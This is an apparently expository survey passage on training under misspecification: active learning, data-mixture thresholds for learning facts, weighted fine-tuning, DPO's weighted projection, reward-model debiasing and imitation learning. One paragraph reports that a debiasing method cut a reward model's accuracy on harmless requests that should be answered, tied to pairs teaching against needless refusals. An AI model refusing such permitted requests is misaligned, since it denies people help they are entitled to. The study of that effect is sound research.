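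In the survey, the best single number is 0.83, and the learner that asks both questions equally often gets 0.55. The first term is 0.044, the second is 0.078, and the third is zero. The learner's choice of questions therefore nearly triples the error, from 0.044 to 0.122. The third term is always zero for single numbers, straight lines and other classes that are linear in their parameters, because in these classes the best model's remaining error is uncorrelated with any change the model could make. In other classes the third term can be negative, but the trained model still can't be better than $f_F$, which is by definition the best in the class.

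From this analysis and a bound that extends Amortila and colleagues' work on misspecification amplification, the paper derives three requirements for the chosen inputs. They should be:

- informative about the parameters
- representative, meaning that the chosen inputs as a group resemble those the model will meet in use
- de-amplifying, meaning that they help the model's two kinds of error offset each other

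The proposed method, R-IDeA, scores each candidate input on each of the three requirements and multiplies the scores. The third score is the hardest to compute because it depends on $f^*$ and $f_F$, which are unknown. The method trains a second model to stand in for $f_F$ and favours inputs where this model and the current one disagree strongly.

The theoretical support for this third score is weak. Suppose the truth is 0 and the best model in the class predicts 1. Current predictions of 11 and −9 are both 10 away from the best model's, but the current model's error relative to the best model adds to the best model's own error in the first case and has the opposite sign in the second. The size of the disagreement cannot distinguish these cases, although in the paper's theorem a large enough disagreement is sufficient. The signs also differ, since a positive product of the two errors raises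 the error in the decomposition, but a positive product on the training inputs lowers the bound.

R-IDeA nevertheless did best in all three of the paper's main experiments with misspecified models:

- In the first, the learner fitted a straight line to a quadratic curve using ten chosen points. Adding representativeness to the standard method made it better than random selection, and R-IDeA improved on that.
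- In the second, it chose 30 places to measure a signal in order to locate two sources, with wrong assumptions about their strength and the background level.
- In the third, it chose ten times at which to take blood samples after a dose of a drug. The drug entered the body at one rate, but the model assumed two.

These results are better evidence for choosing inputs with misspecification in mind than for the three-part explanation. In the straight-line experiment, the third term of the decomposition is zero for the intended inputs, so R-IDeA must have done better by getting closer to the best line. In the other two experiments, R-IDeA's inputs were the least representative of any method compared. Its success also depended on two settings that Tang and colleagues do not yet know how to choose in advance, and with some values of these settings it did worse than random selection.

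When a quadratic model replaced the straight line, so that the model was correctly specified, every method reached a similar final error, however unrepresentative its inputs were. As the invariance claim predicts, the choice of inputs then mainly affected how quickly the model learned.

### Correcting the training loss or only the evaluation

In training, the weights again reduce bias but increase variance. In the earlier example of two proportions near one half that differ by $\Delta$, the unweighted single-number model has a bias of $0.4\Delta$ if the learner chooses both questions equally often. With $M$ labels, the weights reduce the mean squared error only if $\Delta$ is more than about $1/\sqrt M$, which is 10 percentage points with 100 labels and about 3 with 1,000. A small bias matters least when labels are scarce, which is also when active learning is most useful.

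The correction therefore suits models that are clearly too simple to fit the true relationship, such as a linear regression on curved data. Farquhar and colleagues add that it should help more when the data are highly imbalanced, and less when the pool poorly matches the conditions of use, since that mismatch may outweigh the selection bias. Experiments so far give little reason to correct the training loss for a flexible network.

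Evaluation is different because the average loss is a single number that summarises every input. The two-number survey model is exactly right about both questions, with a squared loss of 0.09 on A and 0.16 on B. Its risk under the intended mix is 0.097, but a test set with equally many answers to A and B gives 0.125. Weights of 1.8 on A and 0.2 on B remove this discrepancy, which more capacity would not do. The correction cannot make the model overfit, because the model is already fixed.

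In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used LURE in this way to evaluate language models with few labels. A second model that needed little compute, given a few labelled examples in its prompt, predicted where the model under test would have a high loss, and the researchers labelled more of those inputs. On four text-classification tasks, the typical error in the estimated risk was 32 percent lower than with random selection. The second model could be a tenth the size of the one under test. The method did poorly in one case where many of the dataset's labels were wrong, and its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true error only 88 percent of the time.

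Alternatively, the second model can fill in the missing labels, and its predicted losses can be averaged over the whole pool. The evaluation then depends on whether the second model is well-specified. In the experiments of *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026), this approach had a persistent bias, as did using actively chosen labels without the LURE weights. The estimators with the weights had a bias of about zero. Some newer methods for language models give up the guarantee of unbiasedness. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) notes that one of them lacks a theoretically unbiased estimator and also needs access to the model's internal states, which commercial services do not provide.

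Even a developer who trains without weights has a reason to record the selection probabilities. Labelled datasets often outlast the models used to select them, and someone may later use the labels to fit a much simpler model or to test a different one. Without the probabilities, that person would have to estimate the weights.

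## What data proportions decide in language models

Language-model developers set weights whenever they choose the proportions of their data sources. Most pretraining text comes from the web, and a small part comes from curated, fact-dense sources. In OLMo 2, an open family of models, Wikipedia supplies less than 0.1 percent of the tokens. These proportions are mostly weights on inputs, because the preceding text usually shows whether the source is an encyclopedia, a forum or a computer program. A model that could represent every source would therefore learn the same thing from any mixture, given enough data. Experiments with factual knowledge show that real models can fall far short of this ideal.

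### A threshold for learning facts

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with biographies of invented people. Each biography gives a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, all drawn at random, so a model can only memorise them. The order and wording of the sentences change each time a biography appears in training. The researchers tested each trained model by giving it the start of a sentence, such as one about a person's birthplace, and checking whether it continued with exactly the right answer.

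In the first experiment, models with 14 million to 410 million parameters trained on 32 billion tokens, with 320,000 biographies making up 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent of the mixture. At each proportion, accuracy was close to zero for small models and rose quickly to more than 60 percent once model size passed a threshold. The threshold was lower when biographies made up more of the mixture.

The same jump appears when the model size is fixed and the proportion changes. A 70-million-parameter model learned almost nothing when biographies made up 10 to 25 percent of the mixture, and its accuracy climbed steadily only when their share exceeded 30 percent. A 410-million-parameter model trained with 1.28 million biographies had near-zero accuracy when their share was 30 percent, but 80 percent accuracy when it was 40 percent. Gu and colleagues found similar jumps in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion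 parameters, and in the simple reasoning task of calculating the slope of the line between two points.

Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. At a 20 percent share, training the 70-million-parameter model for 16 times as long, with about 3,000 exposures to each biography, left its accuracy near zero. Above 40 percent, halving the share roughly doubled the training needed to reach a given accuracy, as expected if only the number of exposures mattered. But at 25 percent, reaching 40 percent accuracy took more than 2.9 times as many steps as predicted by a power law fitted to the higher shares.

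### The knapsack account

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by treating a fully trained model as the best possible learner that can store a fixed number of bits of information about the data. Such a learner gives priority to the information that most reduces the average loss over the whole mixture for each bit stored.

If the training data contain only facts, and all of them are equally common, every bit of capacity used to store them is equally valuable. The number of facts learned then grows in proportion to capacity, without a threshold. In web text, however, the most common patterns are the most valuable to learn, so each additional bit of capacity used on it adds less value than the one before.

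For example, suppose ten facts, each the answer to an equally common yes-or-no question, make up 20 percent of the training data. Learning a fact takes one bit and lowers the overall loss by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Suppose the loss on web text is $50/\sqrt m$ when the model uses $m$ bits for it. One more bit for web text then lowers the overall loss by about $0.8 \times 25/m^{1.5}$, which is more than 0.02 as long as $m$ is below 100.

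A model with 90 bits has room for ten facts, but storing them would raise its overall loss from 4.42 to 4.47, because it would have to give up ten bits of web patterns. The best model of that size therefore learns no facts. Beyond 100 bits, new capacity goes to the facts, and with 110 bits the model knows all ten. For a model with 150 bits, the best solution contains no facts if their share of the data is below about 12 percent and all ten if it is above about 13 percent. A small change in the weights can therefore switch the best solution from one kind to another, rather than moving it slightly as in the single-number survey model.

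For web text whose loss falls with capacity $M$ like $M^{-\alpha}$, Gu and colleagues derive the threshold

$$M_{\text{thres}} \sim \left(\frac{1}{rp}\right)^{1/(\alpha+1)},$$

where $r$ is the share of factual data in the mixture and $p$ is how often each fact occurs within that data. Equivalently, the frequency a fact needs in the whole mixture should fall with model size like $M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. They tested this with 10,000 biographies of widely varying frequency. The loss on web text gave an $\alpha$ of 0.283, so the predicted exponent was 1.283, and the measured one was 1.152. By the measured exponent, doubling the size of a model lets it learn facts that are 2.2 times rarer.

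The researchers also studied real facts in three families of open models, using Wikipedia page views to roughly measure how often each fact appears in training data. Larger models generally learned facts with fewer page views, and the relation was roughly a power law, although its slope differed between families. In real training data, some facts are far more common than others, so total knowledge can grow smoothly even if each fact has its own threshold.

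The theory describes a model that has finished learning, but experiments can show only that a model would take impractically long to learn the biographies, not that it would never learn them. Still, the exponent is close to the one the capacity account predicts, and it is hard to see why slow optimisation alone would produce it.

The account also suggests that a model can learn more facts if some are deleted from its training data. If the factual data keep their share of the mixture but contain fewer facts, each fact appears more often and can pass the threshold. The 410-million-parameter model learned almost none of the 1.28 million biographies even at a 30 percent share, which already harmed its other abilities. After the researchers discarded three quarters of the biographies, it scored 23.5 percent on the full set, so it had learned nearly all of the quarter it saw. Accuracy rose to 39.8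 percent when they kept 56 percent of the biographies, but fell to near zero when they kept 62.5 percent.

A less drastic remedy is to state the facts more briefly. Gu and colleagues supplemented a set of real Wikipedia biographies with compressed entries containing only a name, birth date and occupation, while keeping their combined share of the training data at 10 percent. Adding entries equal to 10 percent of the original biography text roughly doubled how often each fact appeared and quadrupled the number of facts learned. Adding entries equal to 30 percent tripled the frequency and increased the number learned twentyfold.

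### Predicting the best mixture for a larger model

Developers usually test mixtures on small models because large ones are expensive to train. If capacity decides what a model learns from each source, however, the best mixture for a small model may be wrong for a large one. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, propose a formula called CAMEL that includes model size. They assume that the text is made up of a few underlying domains, and that a domain given capacity $m_i$ has a loss of $C_i + A_i/m_i^{a_i}$. Training divides the total capacity $M$ so as to minimise the average loss, with each domain weighted by its share $\eta_i$ of the mixture. The solution is

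$$m_i = \left(\frac{a_i A_i \eta_i}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(a_i+1)},$$

where $\lambda$ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to $M$. With two equally difficult domains and both exponents equal to 0.3, a domain with 10 percent of the data gets about 16 percent of the capacity, and one with 20 percent gets about 26 percent.

Substituting this solution into the validation loss, the loss on held-out text, gives the mixture law

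$$L(\eta, M) = C + \sum_i \frac{K_i}{\eta_i^{\alpha_i} M^{\beta_i}}.$$

The constants come from fitting the formula to training runs. If $a_i$ is 0.3, then $\alpha_i$ is about 0.23 and $\beta_i$ is 0.3. In that case, doubling a domain's share removes about 15 percent of its avoidable loss, and doubling the model's size removes about 19 percent.

This law has no threshold below which a domain receives no capacity, because the assumed loss makes the first bit of capacity in any domain extremely valuable. In the knapsack account, a bit of factual knowledge has a fixed, limited value, so facts can receive no capacity. The law therefore suits broad domains such as mathematics or code better than individual facts.

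The law's derivation also assumes that the exponents $a_i$ are nearly equal and that the shares vary little. If the exponents were exactly equal, each domain would keep the same fraction of the capacity at every model size, but Li and colleagues report evidence against this. The loss on mathematics fell 2.4 times as much between their small and large models as between their small and medium ones, while the loss on knowledge text fell 4.3 times as much. They interpret the difference as a shift of capacity between domains, which their solution allows only if the exponents differ. It seems safer to treat the law as a formula that fits well than as a description of what happens inside the network.

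They fitted it to as many as 66 runs, covering six model sizes and eleven mixtures: a reference and ten variants that each raised or lowered one domain's share by a fifth. It predicted the loss of a larger model more accurately than two earlier laws, however many runs they used for the fit. They then used it to choose the mixture for the final stage of training a model with 55 billion parameters, of which 1.2 billion are active at a time. These are the weighted averages over seven benchmarks:

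| How the mixture was chosen | Score |
|---|---|
| By hand, from trials on the full-size model | 49.6 |
| Tuned on small models and copied | 51.4 |
| First earlier mixture law | 51.9 |
| Second earlier mixture law | 52.6 |
| CAMEL | 53.2 |

The lead over the second earlier law is small, but CAMEL also needed less than half as much computation to find its mixture. As model size increased, the mixture it produced contained a larger share of knowledge text and smaller shares of mathematics and code.

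### Too little capacity or too little data

Raising the share of a small source also means the model trains on the same text more often. Beyond some point, the model memorises that text and gets worse at predicting new text from the same source. This is an estimation error caused by too little data, and it needs a different remedy from an error caused by too little capacity.

In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) studied repetition in more than 2,000 training runs with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. In the main experiments, they mixed a limited amount of German text with unlimited English text. With 50 million German tokens and 10 billion training tokens in total, a 10 percent German share means 20 passes through the German text. As the number of passes grew, the loss on new German text fell and then rose. The best number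 of passes increased with the length of training and reached 15 to 20, far more than the usual limit of about four when an entire dataset is repeated. The fresh English text seems to slow overfitting.

Their formula for the loss on the scarce source has separate terms for capacity and data:

$$L = E + \gamma h + C N^{-\beta} + B N^{\delta} D^{-\alpha}.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $h$ is the scarce source's share, and $D$ is the effective amount of data, in which each further pass counts for less. The term with $C$ represents limited capacity and shrinks as the model grows. The term with $B$ represents limited data and, for a given amount of data, grows with model size. In the experiments, larger models started to overfit sooner, but they always reached a lower loss before that point. When Sedova and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller models and tested it on the largest, it accounted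 for 65 percent of the weighted variation in loss for German and 73 percent for mathematics, so it is a rough guide.

Training on more varied text of lower quality can be better than repeating a smaller set of higher-quality text. With 30 billion tokens of training, using the best 10 percent of a web collection as the scarce source gave a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the best 1 percent, which had to be repeated much more often.

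Small experiments can also mislead because they repeat data less than full training runs do. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect by changing only the length of training. They mixed WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles with 117 million tokens, with web text, and looked for the mixture that gave the best predictions of new WikiText articles. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters and 3.74 billion training tokens, the best WikiText share was 15 percent, or about five passes through the set. In a trial with a sixteenth as many tokens, the best mixture appeared to be WikiText alone, because even then the model would read it only twice. The same mixture in the full run would mean 32 passes.

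The remedy is to shrink the WikiText collection by the same factor as the training run, so that at each WikiText share the model makes as many passes over the collection as in the full run. A single short trial then came within 10 percentage points of the best mixture, instead of missing it by 85. The method failed for the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, because the reduced collection had too little text for it to learn from.

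That small model did best with about 24 passes in the full run, a WikiText share of about 75 percent, compared with 15 percent for the largest model. Zhou and colleagues evaluated both models only on WikiText. The shares probably differ because the small model loses accuracy on WikiText if it uses capacity for web text, whereas the large model has enough capacity for both and mainly needs to avoid memorising. Most configurations were run only once, but the gap between 15 and 75 percent is much too large to be noise.

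A developer can often tell whether a model lacks capacity or data by testing it on its training text. The 70-million-parameter model in the biography experiments could not recall facts it had seen 3,000 times, which suggests it lacked capacity. A model that predicts its repeated German text well but does badly on new German text has too little data, and increasing the share of the same text would make it do worse on new text.

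### Weighting answers in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning often weights answers as well as prompts, and such weights change what even a model with unlimited capacity learns. Qin and Springenberg (2025) give an example with two levers in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*. The left lever pays out half the time and the right one always does. The data come from someone who pulled each lever equally often, and a curator keeps only the successful pulls. Twice as many of these are on the right, so ordinary fine-tuning produces a model that pulls right two thirds of the time and wins 5/6 of the time, although it would win every time if it always pulled right.

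Their method, importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning, multiplies each kept example by

$$\frac{q(\text{answer})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{answer})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy that produced the data and $q$ is a slightly older copy of the model in training. If $q$ pulls right two thirds of the time, right pulls get a weight of 4/3 and left pulls 2/3. The weighted data then contain four right pulls for every left one. The next update makes the ratio eight to one, and so on until the model always pulls right. The weights have the form of importance weights, but the distribution they correct towards moves with the model. As with the earlier example of training on selected outputs, repeated selection drives the model towards a single answer.

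Here that answer is the best one. In general, the process could also discard good answers that are less likely under the current model, so Qin and Springenberg clip or smooth the weights. Another version also includes training examples in proportion to a quality score. The weights above don't measure quality, which enters only through the initial decision to keep successful answers.

They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 worked solutions to difficult problems. With reweighting, it solved 66.7 percent of a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 56.7 percent after ordinary fine-tuning on the same solutions, and scored 64.1 instead of 60.6 percent on a set of science questions. The competition has only 30 problems, so the first gain is three problems. Google's Gemini had written the solutions, and the researchers had no access to its probabilities, so they used the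 Qwen model's starting probabilities for $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ instead. The weights therefore do not correct for how the data were produced.

### Preference optimisation as a weighted projection

Developers also fine-tune on comparisons, in which a person sees two answers and picks the better one. The standard method first trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and then uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It treats the language model $\pi_\theta$ as if it contained a reward of its own,

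$$r_\theta(a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before fine-tuning and $\beta$ controls how far training may move away from it. Both methods usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability $\sigma(r(a)-r(b))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

The argument that DPO is equivalent to the standard method assumes that the language model can represent every possible assignment of probabilities to answers. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show what happens without that assumption. With unlimited data, DPO returns the reward

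$$\arg\min_{r \in \mathcal R} \sum_{a,b} n_{a,b}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*_{a,b}\,\|\,p^r_{a,b}\big).$$

$\mathcal R$ contains the rewards that the language model can represent, $n_{a,b}$ is the number of times people compared $a$ with $b$, and $p^*$ and $p^r$ are the preference probabilities under the true reward and under $r$. DPO thus projects the true reward onto $\mathcal R$, weighting each pair by its number of comparisons. These numbers help determine which answers the model favours, unless $\mathcal R$ contains the true reward, in which case they don't matter.

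In their example there are three answers with true rewards of 2 (best), 1 (fair) and 0 (poor), and the model starts by giving each a probability of one third. It has a single parameter $\theta$. Its probabilities for the fair, best and poor answers are proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can favour the fair answer over the poor one only by making the best answer less likely. With $\beta = 1$, the solutions are:

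| Comparisons (fair–poor : fair–best : best–poor) | Fair | Best | Poor | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 20 : 1 : 1 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.86 |

In the last row, the people comparing the answers still prefer the best one, and data is plentiful. But the model favours the fair answer and does worse than before training, because most comparisons are between the fair and poor answers. The reversal happens once these comparisons are about 3.6 times as common as each of the other two kinds. Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model could not lower the average reward in this way, even for the same limited model.

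Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number $\delta(a)$ to the implicit reward of each answer in the training data. These numbers absorb the part of the true reward that the language model cannot represent. Unrestricted, they could absorb the whole reward and leave the model nothing to learn, so a penalty confines them to reward changes that would not alter the direction in which reinforcement learning first moves the parameters. In the example, the fair and best answers must therefore get the same $\delta$. With $\delta = 1.5$ for both and $\theta = -0.5$, their rewards become 1 and 2, the correct values, regardless of the numbers of comparisons. The general guarantee holds only when $\beta$ is large enough to keep the model close to its starting point.

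Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general preference data raised its accuracy on a broad set of exam questions from 25.4 percent to 27.1 percent with DPO and to 39.3 percent with AuxDPO. After training on preferences made from questions in the same exam set, accuracy was 46.6 percent with DPO and 52.0 percent with AuxDPO. AuxDPO also beat DPO on two smaller models. The gains are large, but the experiments do not establish that the numbers of comparisons caused DPO's errors. Training on the same comparisons in different proportions could test this.

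### Preferences that no reward can fit

A reward model can be misspecified even if it can assign any score to any answer. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) shows that the reward learned from comparisons depends on the policy that generated the answers, because each answer's score is implicitly a comparison with the other answers in the data. This dependence occurs only when no set of scores can reproduce the preferences. If some set of scores fits them all, the invariance claim applies, and any sampling that includes enough of the pairs gives the same scores, apart from an added constant.

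In one of their examples, three equally large groups of people each have a firm preference about one pair of answers and are indifferent about the other two pairs. Overall, people choose Y over X, X over Z, and Z over Y, each two thirds of the time. No set of scores can represent this cycle. If 80 percent of the generated answers are X and 10 percent each are Y and Z, most comparisons involve X, and the best-fitting scores are about 0.48 for Y, 0 for X and −0.48 for Z. If 80 percent are Z instead, X gets the highest score and Y the lowest. A developer who then trains a language model to maximise the score will get a different favourite answer in each case, although nobody's preferences have changed.

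Munos and colleagues recommend a preference model that takes both answers as input and predicts which one a person will choose. This model can represent the circle by giving each pair its own probability, so how often each pair occurs no longer affects the solution. Because the preference model provides no single score to maximise, Munos and colleagues train the language model to produce answers that people would prefer, on average, to those of any competing model. In the example with equal groups, the solution is to give X, Y and Z equally often.

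### Computing weights to remove a bias

If the weights influence what a model learns, a developer can try to work backwards from the desired behaviour to the weights. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) did this in *Patterning in Practice* for a reward model that favoured long and elaborately formatted answers. They measured the bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs correct answers with wrong ones. The correct answer is longer or more formatted than the wrong one in the Easy part, matches its style in the Normal part, and is less elaborate in the Hard part.

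The method, called patterning, has three steps:

1. Train the reward model normally, then sample many slightly altered versions of it that still fit the training data.
2. For each training pair, measure how the loss on that pair varies together with the loss on each part of the benchmark. If versions with a lower loss on the pair also tend to have a lower loss on the Hard part, giving the pair more weight should improve performance on the Hard part.
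3. Compute the smallest change in the weights that should produce the desired changes in benchmark loss, and retrain.

The weight of pair $j$ is

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\hat\chi^{\dagger} d\mu)_j,$$

where $\hat\chi$ contains the measurements from the second step with their signs reversed, $\hat\chi^\dagger$ is its pseudo-inverse, $d\mu$ lists the desired changes and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The main target was to raise the loss on the Easy part, lower it on the Hard part and lower it slightly on the Normal part. A finer target set separate goals for five subject areas.

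Wang and colleagues applied this to 74,508 preference pairs and a 9-billion-parameter reward model built on Gemma 2. These are the accuracies in percent, averaged over five runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Main target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
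| Finer target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With the main target, the gain on the Hard part came with an almost equal loss on the Easy part. The researchers partly intended this, since a model that ignores style loses a helpful clue on the Easy part. But they also used RM-Bench both to compute the weights and to measure the result, which favours the method, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the settings. The effect also varied by domain, with accuracy on Hard questions rising from 29.9 to 65.9 percent for chat but only from 29.1 to 29.4 percent for code.

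The worst side effect was a drop in accuracy, from 96.3 to 52.2 percent, on the Easy versions of harmless requests that a model should answer rather than refuse. The researchers traced much of this drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. These pairs teach the reward model not to favour needless refusals, but because their better answer is also the longer one, a correction against length tends to counteract what they teach. An ablation confirmed this explanation. One advantage of attaching a weight to each pair is that researchers can trace a failure to particular examples.

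The weights do more than penalise length. Their correlation with the difference in word count was only −0.23, and weighting by length alone worked much worse. About 5 percent of the weights were negative, and for those pairs the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers. Patterning therefore changes some of the recorded preferences as well as their importance, and even the positive weights depend on which answer people preferred. Extra capacity would probably not undo such changes. Consistent with this, weights computed on the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias in Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and partly reduced it in a Llama model.

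## Imitators that cannot match their demonstrator

An imitator that acts over many steps affects its own inputs. If a self-driving car steers slightly too far to the right, its next camera image is taken from a part of the road where the human driver rarely went. The distribution of inputs on which its errors matter therefore depends on what it has learned. A fare model's input distribution stays the same whatever the model learns, because its predictions don't change which rides people take.

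Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues call this feedback-driven covariate shift in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021). In their example, a car approaches a yellow light. Drivers who are braking usually keep braking, so the previous action predicts the current one almost perfectly. A model trained on recordings therefore learns to repeat its last action. Its error on held-out recordings is tiny, but once it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking.

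Other researchers blamed such failures on models mistaking what causes the driver's actions. Spencer and colleagues reply that if the model sees everything that influences the driver, the problem is too little data or a model class that cannot represent the driver's behavior. Drivers rarely change pedals in the recordings, so a limited model loses little average accuracy by getting those moments wrong. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, therefore recommends testing imitators on complete tasks as well as on held-out recordings.

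### Three regimes

Suppose a task has $T$ steps, and the imitator chooses a different action from the demonstrator in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the recorded situations. If its mistakes did not affect later situations, it would make about $T\varepsilon$ of them per run. But a mistake can lead to a situation the demonstrator never encountered, and the imitator may then be wrong at every remaining step, so the total can grow like $T^2\varepsilon$. With 100 steps and an error of 0.1 percent, $T\varepsilon$ is 0.1 mistakes per run and $T^2\varepsilon$ is 10.

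Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes, assuming unlimited data:

| Regime | Class contains the demonstrator | Recordings cover the imitator's situations | Mistakes with cloning | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | None | None needed |
| "Goldilocks" | No | Yes | Up to $TC\varepsilon$ | Reweight the recordings: order $T\varepsilon$ |
| Hard | No | No | Up to $T^2\varepsilon$ | Ask the demonstrator again: order $T\varepsilon$ |

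In the easy regime, the imitator can learn to act correctly in every recorded situation. Its first action then matches the demonstrator's, so its second situation is one the demonstrator could also have met, and the same holds at every later step. The imitator therefore doesn't need examples of situations the demonstrator couldn't have met.

In the Goldilocks regime, $C$ is the density ratio, the largest factor by which the imitator can visit any situation more often than the demonstrator does. (If $C$ is larger than $T$, the limit is $T^2\varepsilon$ instead.) This is the same effect as misspecification amplification.

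These figures count mistakes. If some mistakes are worse than others, the bounds of order $T\varepsilon$ also contain a factor $u$, the largest loss a single mistake can cause if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Driving off a cliff loses the whole remaining journey, so $u$ can be as large as $T$. The total loss can then reach $T^2\varepsilon$ with every method, including asking the demonstrator again.

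### A car with two possible policies

Suppose a gust of wind pushes a car from its lane onto the shoulder in one step out of 100, and the human driver always steers back at once. The imitator's class contains only two policies. "Straight" always drives straight ahead. "Return" steers back from the shoulder, but in 2 percent of the steps in the lane it mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and swerves onto the shoulder. These are their average results over 100 steps, starting in the lane:

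| Policy | Error on the recordings | Steps on the shoulder | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1.0% | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| Return | 2.0% | 2.9 | 1.9 |

Behaviour cloning chooses Straight because the driver spent only about one step in 100 on the shoulder. The first gust pushes Straight onto the shoulder, where it stays for the rest of the run. It is on the shoulder about 37 times as often as the driver was, so $C$ is about 37, and its 36.6 mistakes equal the limit $TC\varepsilon$.

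The recordings contain enough information to avoid this. Each recording can be weighted by how often Straight visits its situation divided by how often the driver does, which gives a weight of 37 on the shoulder and 0.64 in the lane. With these weights, Straight's error is 36.6 percent and Return's is 1.3 percent, so training chooses Return.

### Weights that depend on the result of training

The correct weights depend on where the finished policy will go, but the developer needs them to train that policy. In the example, the weights computed for Straight are wrong for Return, which spends far less time on the shoulder.

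Spencer and colleagues' method, ALICE, handles this circularity with a simulator, which shows where a policy goes without any further help from the demonstrator. In one version, the developer trains a separate policy for each time step. By the time training reaches step 10, the policies for steps 1 to 9 are fixed, so the simulator can generate the situations that step 10 will meet. The version for a single policy works in rounds:

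1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record the situations it meets.
2. Estimate the density ratio between these situations and the demonstrator's, and use it to weight the recordings.
3. Add the weighted losses to those from earlier rounds, and train a new policy on all of them.
4. After the last round, keep the policy that does best on validation data.

In the example, the first round switches the learner from Straight to Return. The second round gives the shoulder a weight of only 2.9, because Return rarely goes there. Straight's error is now 2.9 percent and Return's is 1.9 percent, so training produces Return again and the process has settled.

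The learned policy's cost is guaranteed to exceed the demonstrator's by at most $Tu(\varepsilon+\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the error in the estimated ratio. But $\varepsilon$ is now the error on the *weighted* recordings, which is 1.9 percent in the example, compared with 1.0 percent for cloning. Reweighting therefore helps only if the class contains a policy that does well in the situations its own actions lead to.

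The analysis also does not account for how uneven weights reduce the effective sample size. In the first round of the example, the effective sample size is 7 percent of the recordings. In the second round it is 96 percent, because a policy that stays close to the demonstrator's path needs only mild correction. Spencer and colleagues suggest flattening the weights.

### Asking the demonstrator again

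Now suppose the driver made all the recordings on windless days and never touched the shoulder. The imitator swerves onto the shoulder in one of every 1,000 steps it spends in the lane, then keeps driving straight because it has seen no examples of how to return. It makes 4.9 mistakes on average in 100 steps and 18.8 in 200, so doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the mistakes. Reweighting cannot help because the data contains no recordings from the shoulder.

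The standard remedy is DAgger (data aggregation). As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it, the developer runs the learned policy, asks the demonstrator for the correct action in each situation the policy reached, adds the answers to the training data and retrains. After a few rounds, the data include the situations that the imitator's mistakes create. If the car learns to return from the shoulder immediately, it makes on average 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps and 0.2 in 200.

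The answers can be hard to get. Spencer and colleagues note that a human would have to give split-second steering commands while the car ignores them and follows its own policy. Some robot developers instead let the policy commit to several actions at a time, so it makes fewer decisions and errors have fewer chances to compound.

It is unclear how often real tasks fall into each regime. Spencer and colleagues suspect that the Goldilocks regime is common, but they could not test this on the standard benchmarks. They cloned demonstrators on seven simulated control tasks, using 25 recorded runs for each, and plain cloning nearly matched the demonstrator on most of them. On a two-legged walker, the clone scored 5,349 and the demonstrator 5,496. The largest gap was on a four-legged "ant", where the clone scored 3,353 and the demonstrator 4,186, but the clone's results varied widely between runs.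 They conclude that these benchmarks belong to the easy regime. Since plain cloning left little room for ALICE to improve, the support for ALICE is theoretical.

### The next-token barrier

A language model also meets its own mistakes, because it generates each token from a text that includes its earlier ones. Rohatgi and colleagues studied how this affects a sequence of $H$ tokens. They measure the difference between the model's distribution $P$ over whole sequences and the true distribution $Q$ by the squared Hellinger distance,

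$$D^2(P,Q) = \sum_s \big(\sqrt{P(s)}-\sqrt{Q(s)}\big)^2,$$

which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no sequence in common. If a judge scores texts between 0 and 1, the model's average score is at most $D$ below that of the true distribution, whatever the judge's taste.

If the class contains the true distribution, the error does not grow with sequence length. The log losses of the tokens sum to the log loss of the whole sequence, so next-token training is also maximum likelihood for sequences. With $n$ training sequences and a class of $|\Pi|$ models, $D^2$ is at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ with probability $1-\delta$. For a million models, 100,000 sequences and $\delta = 0.05$, the average score falls by less than 0.02, whether the sequences have 100 tokens or 10,000.

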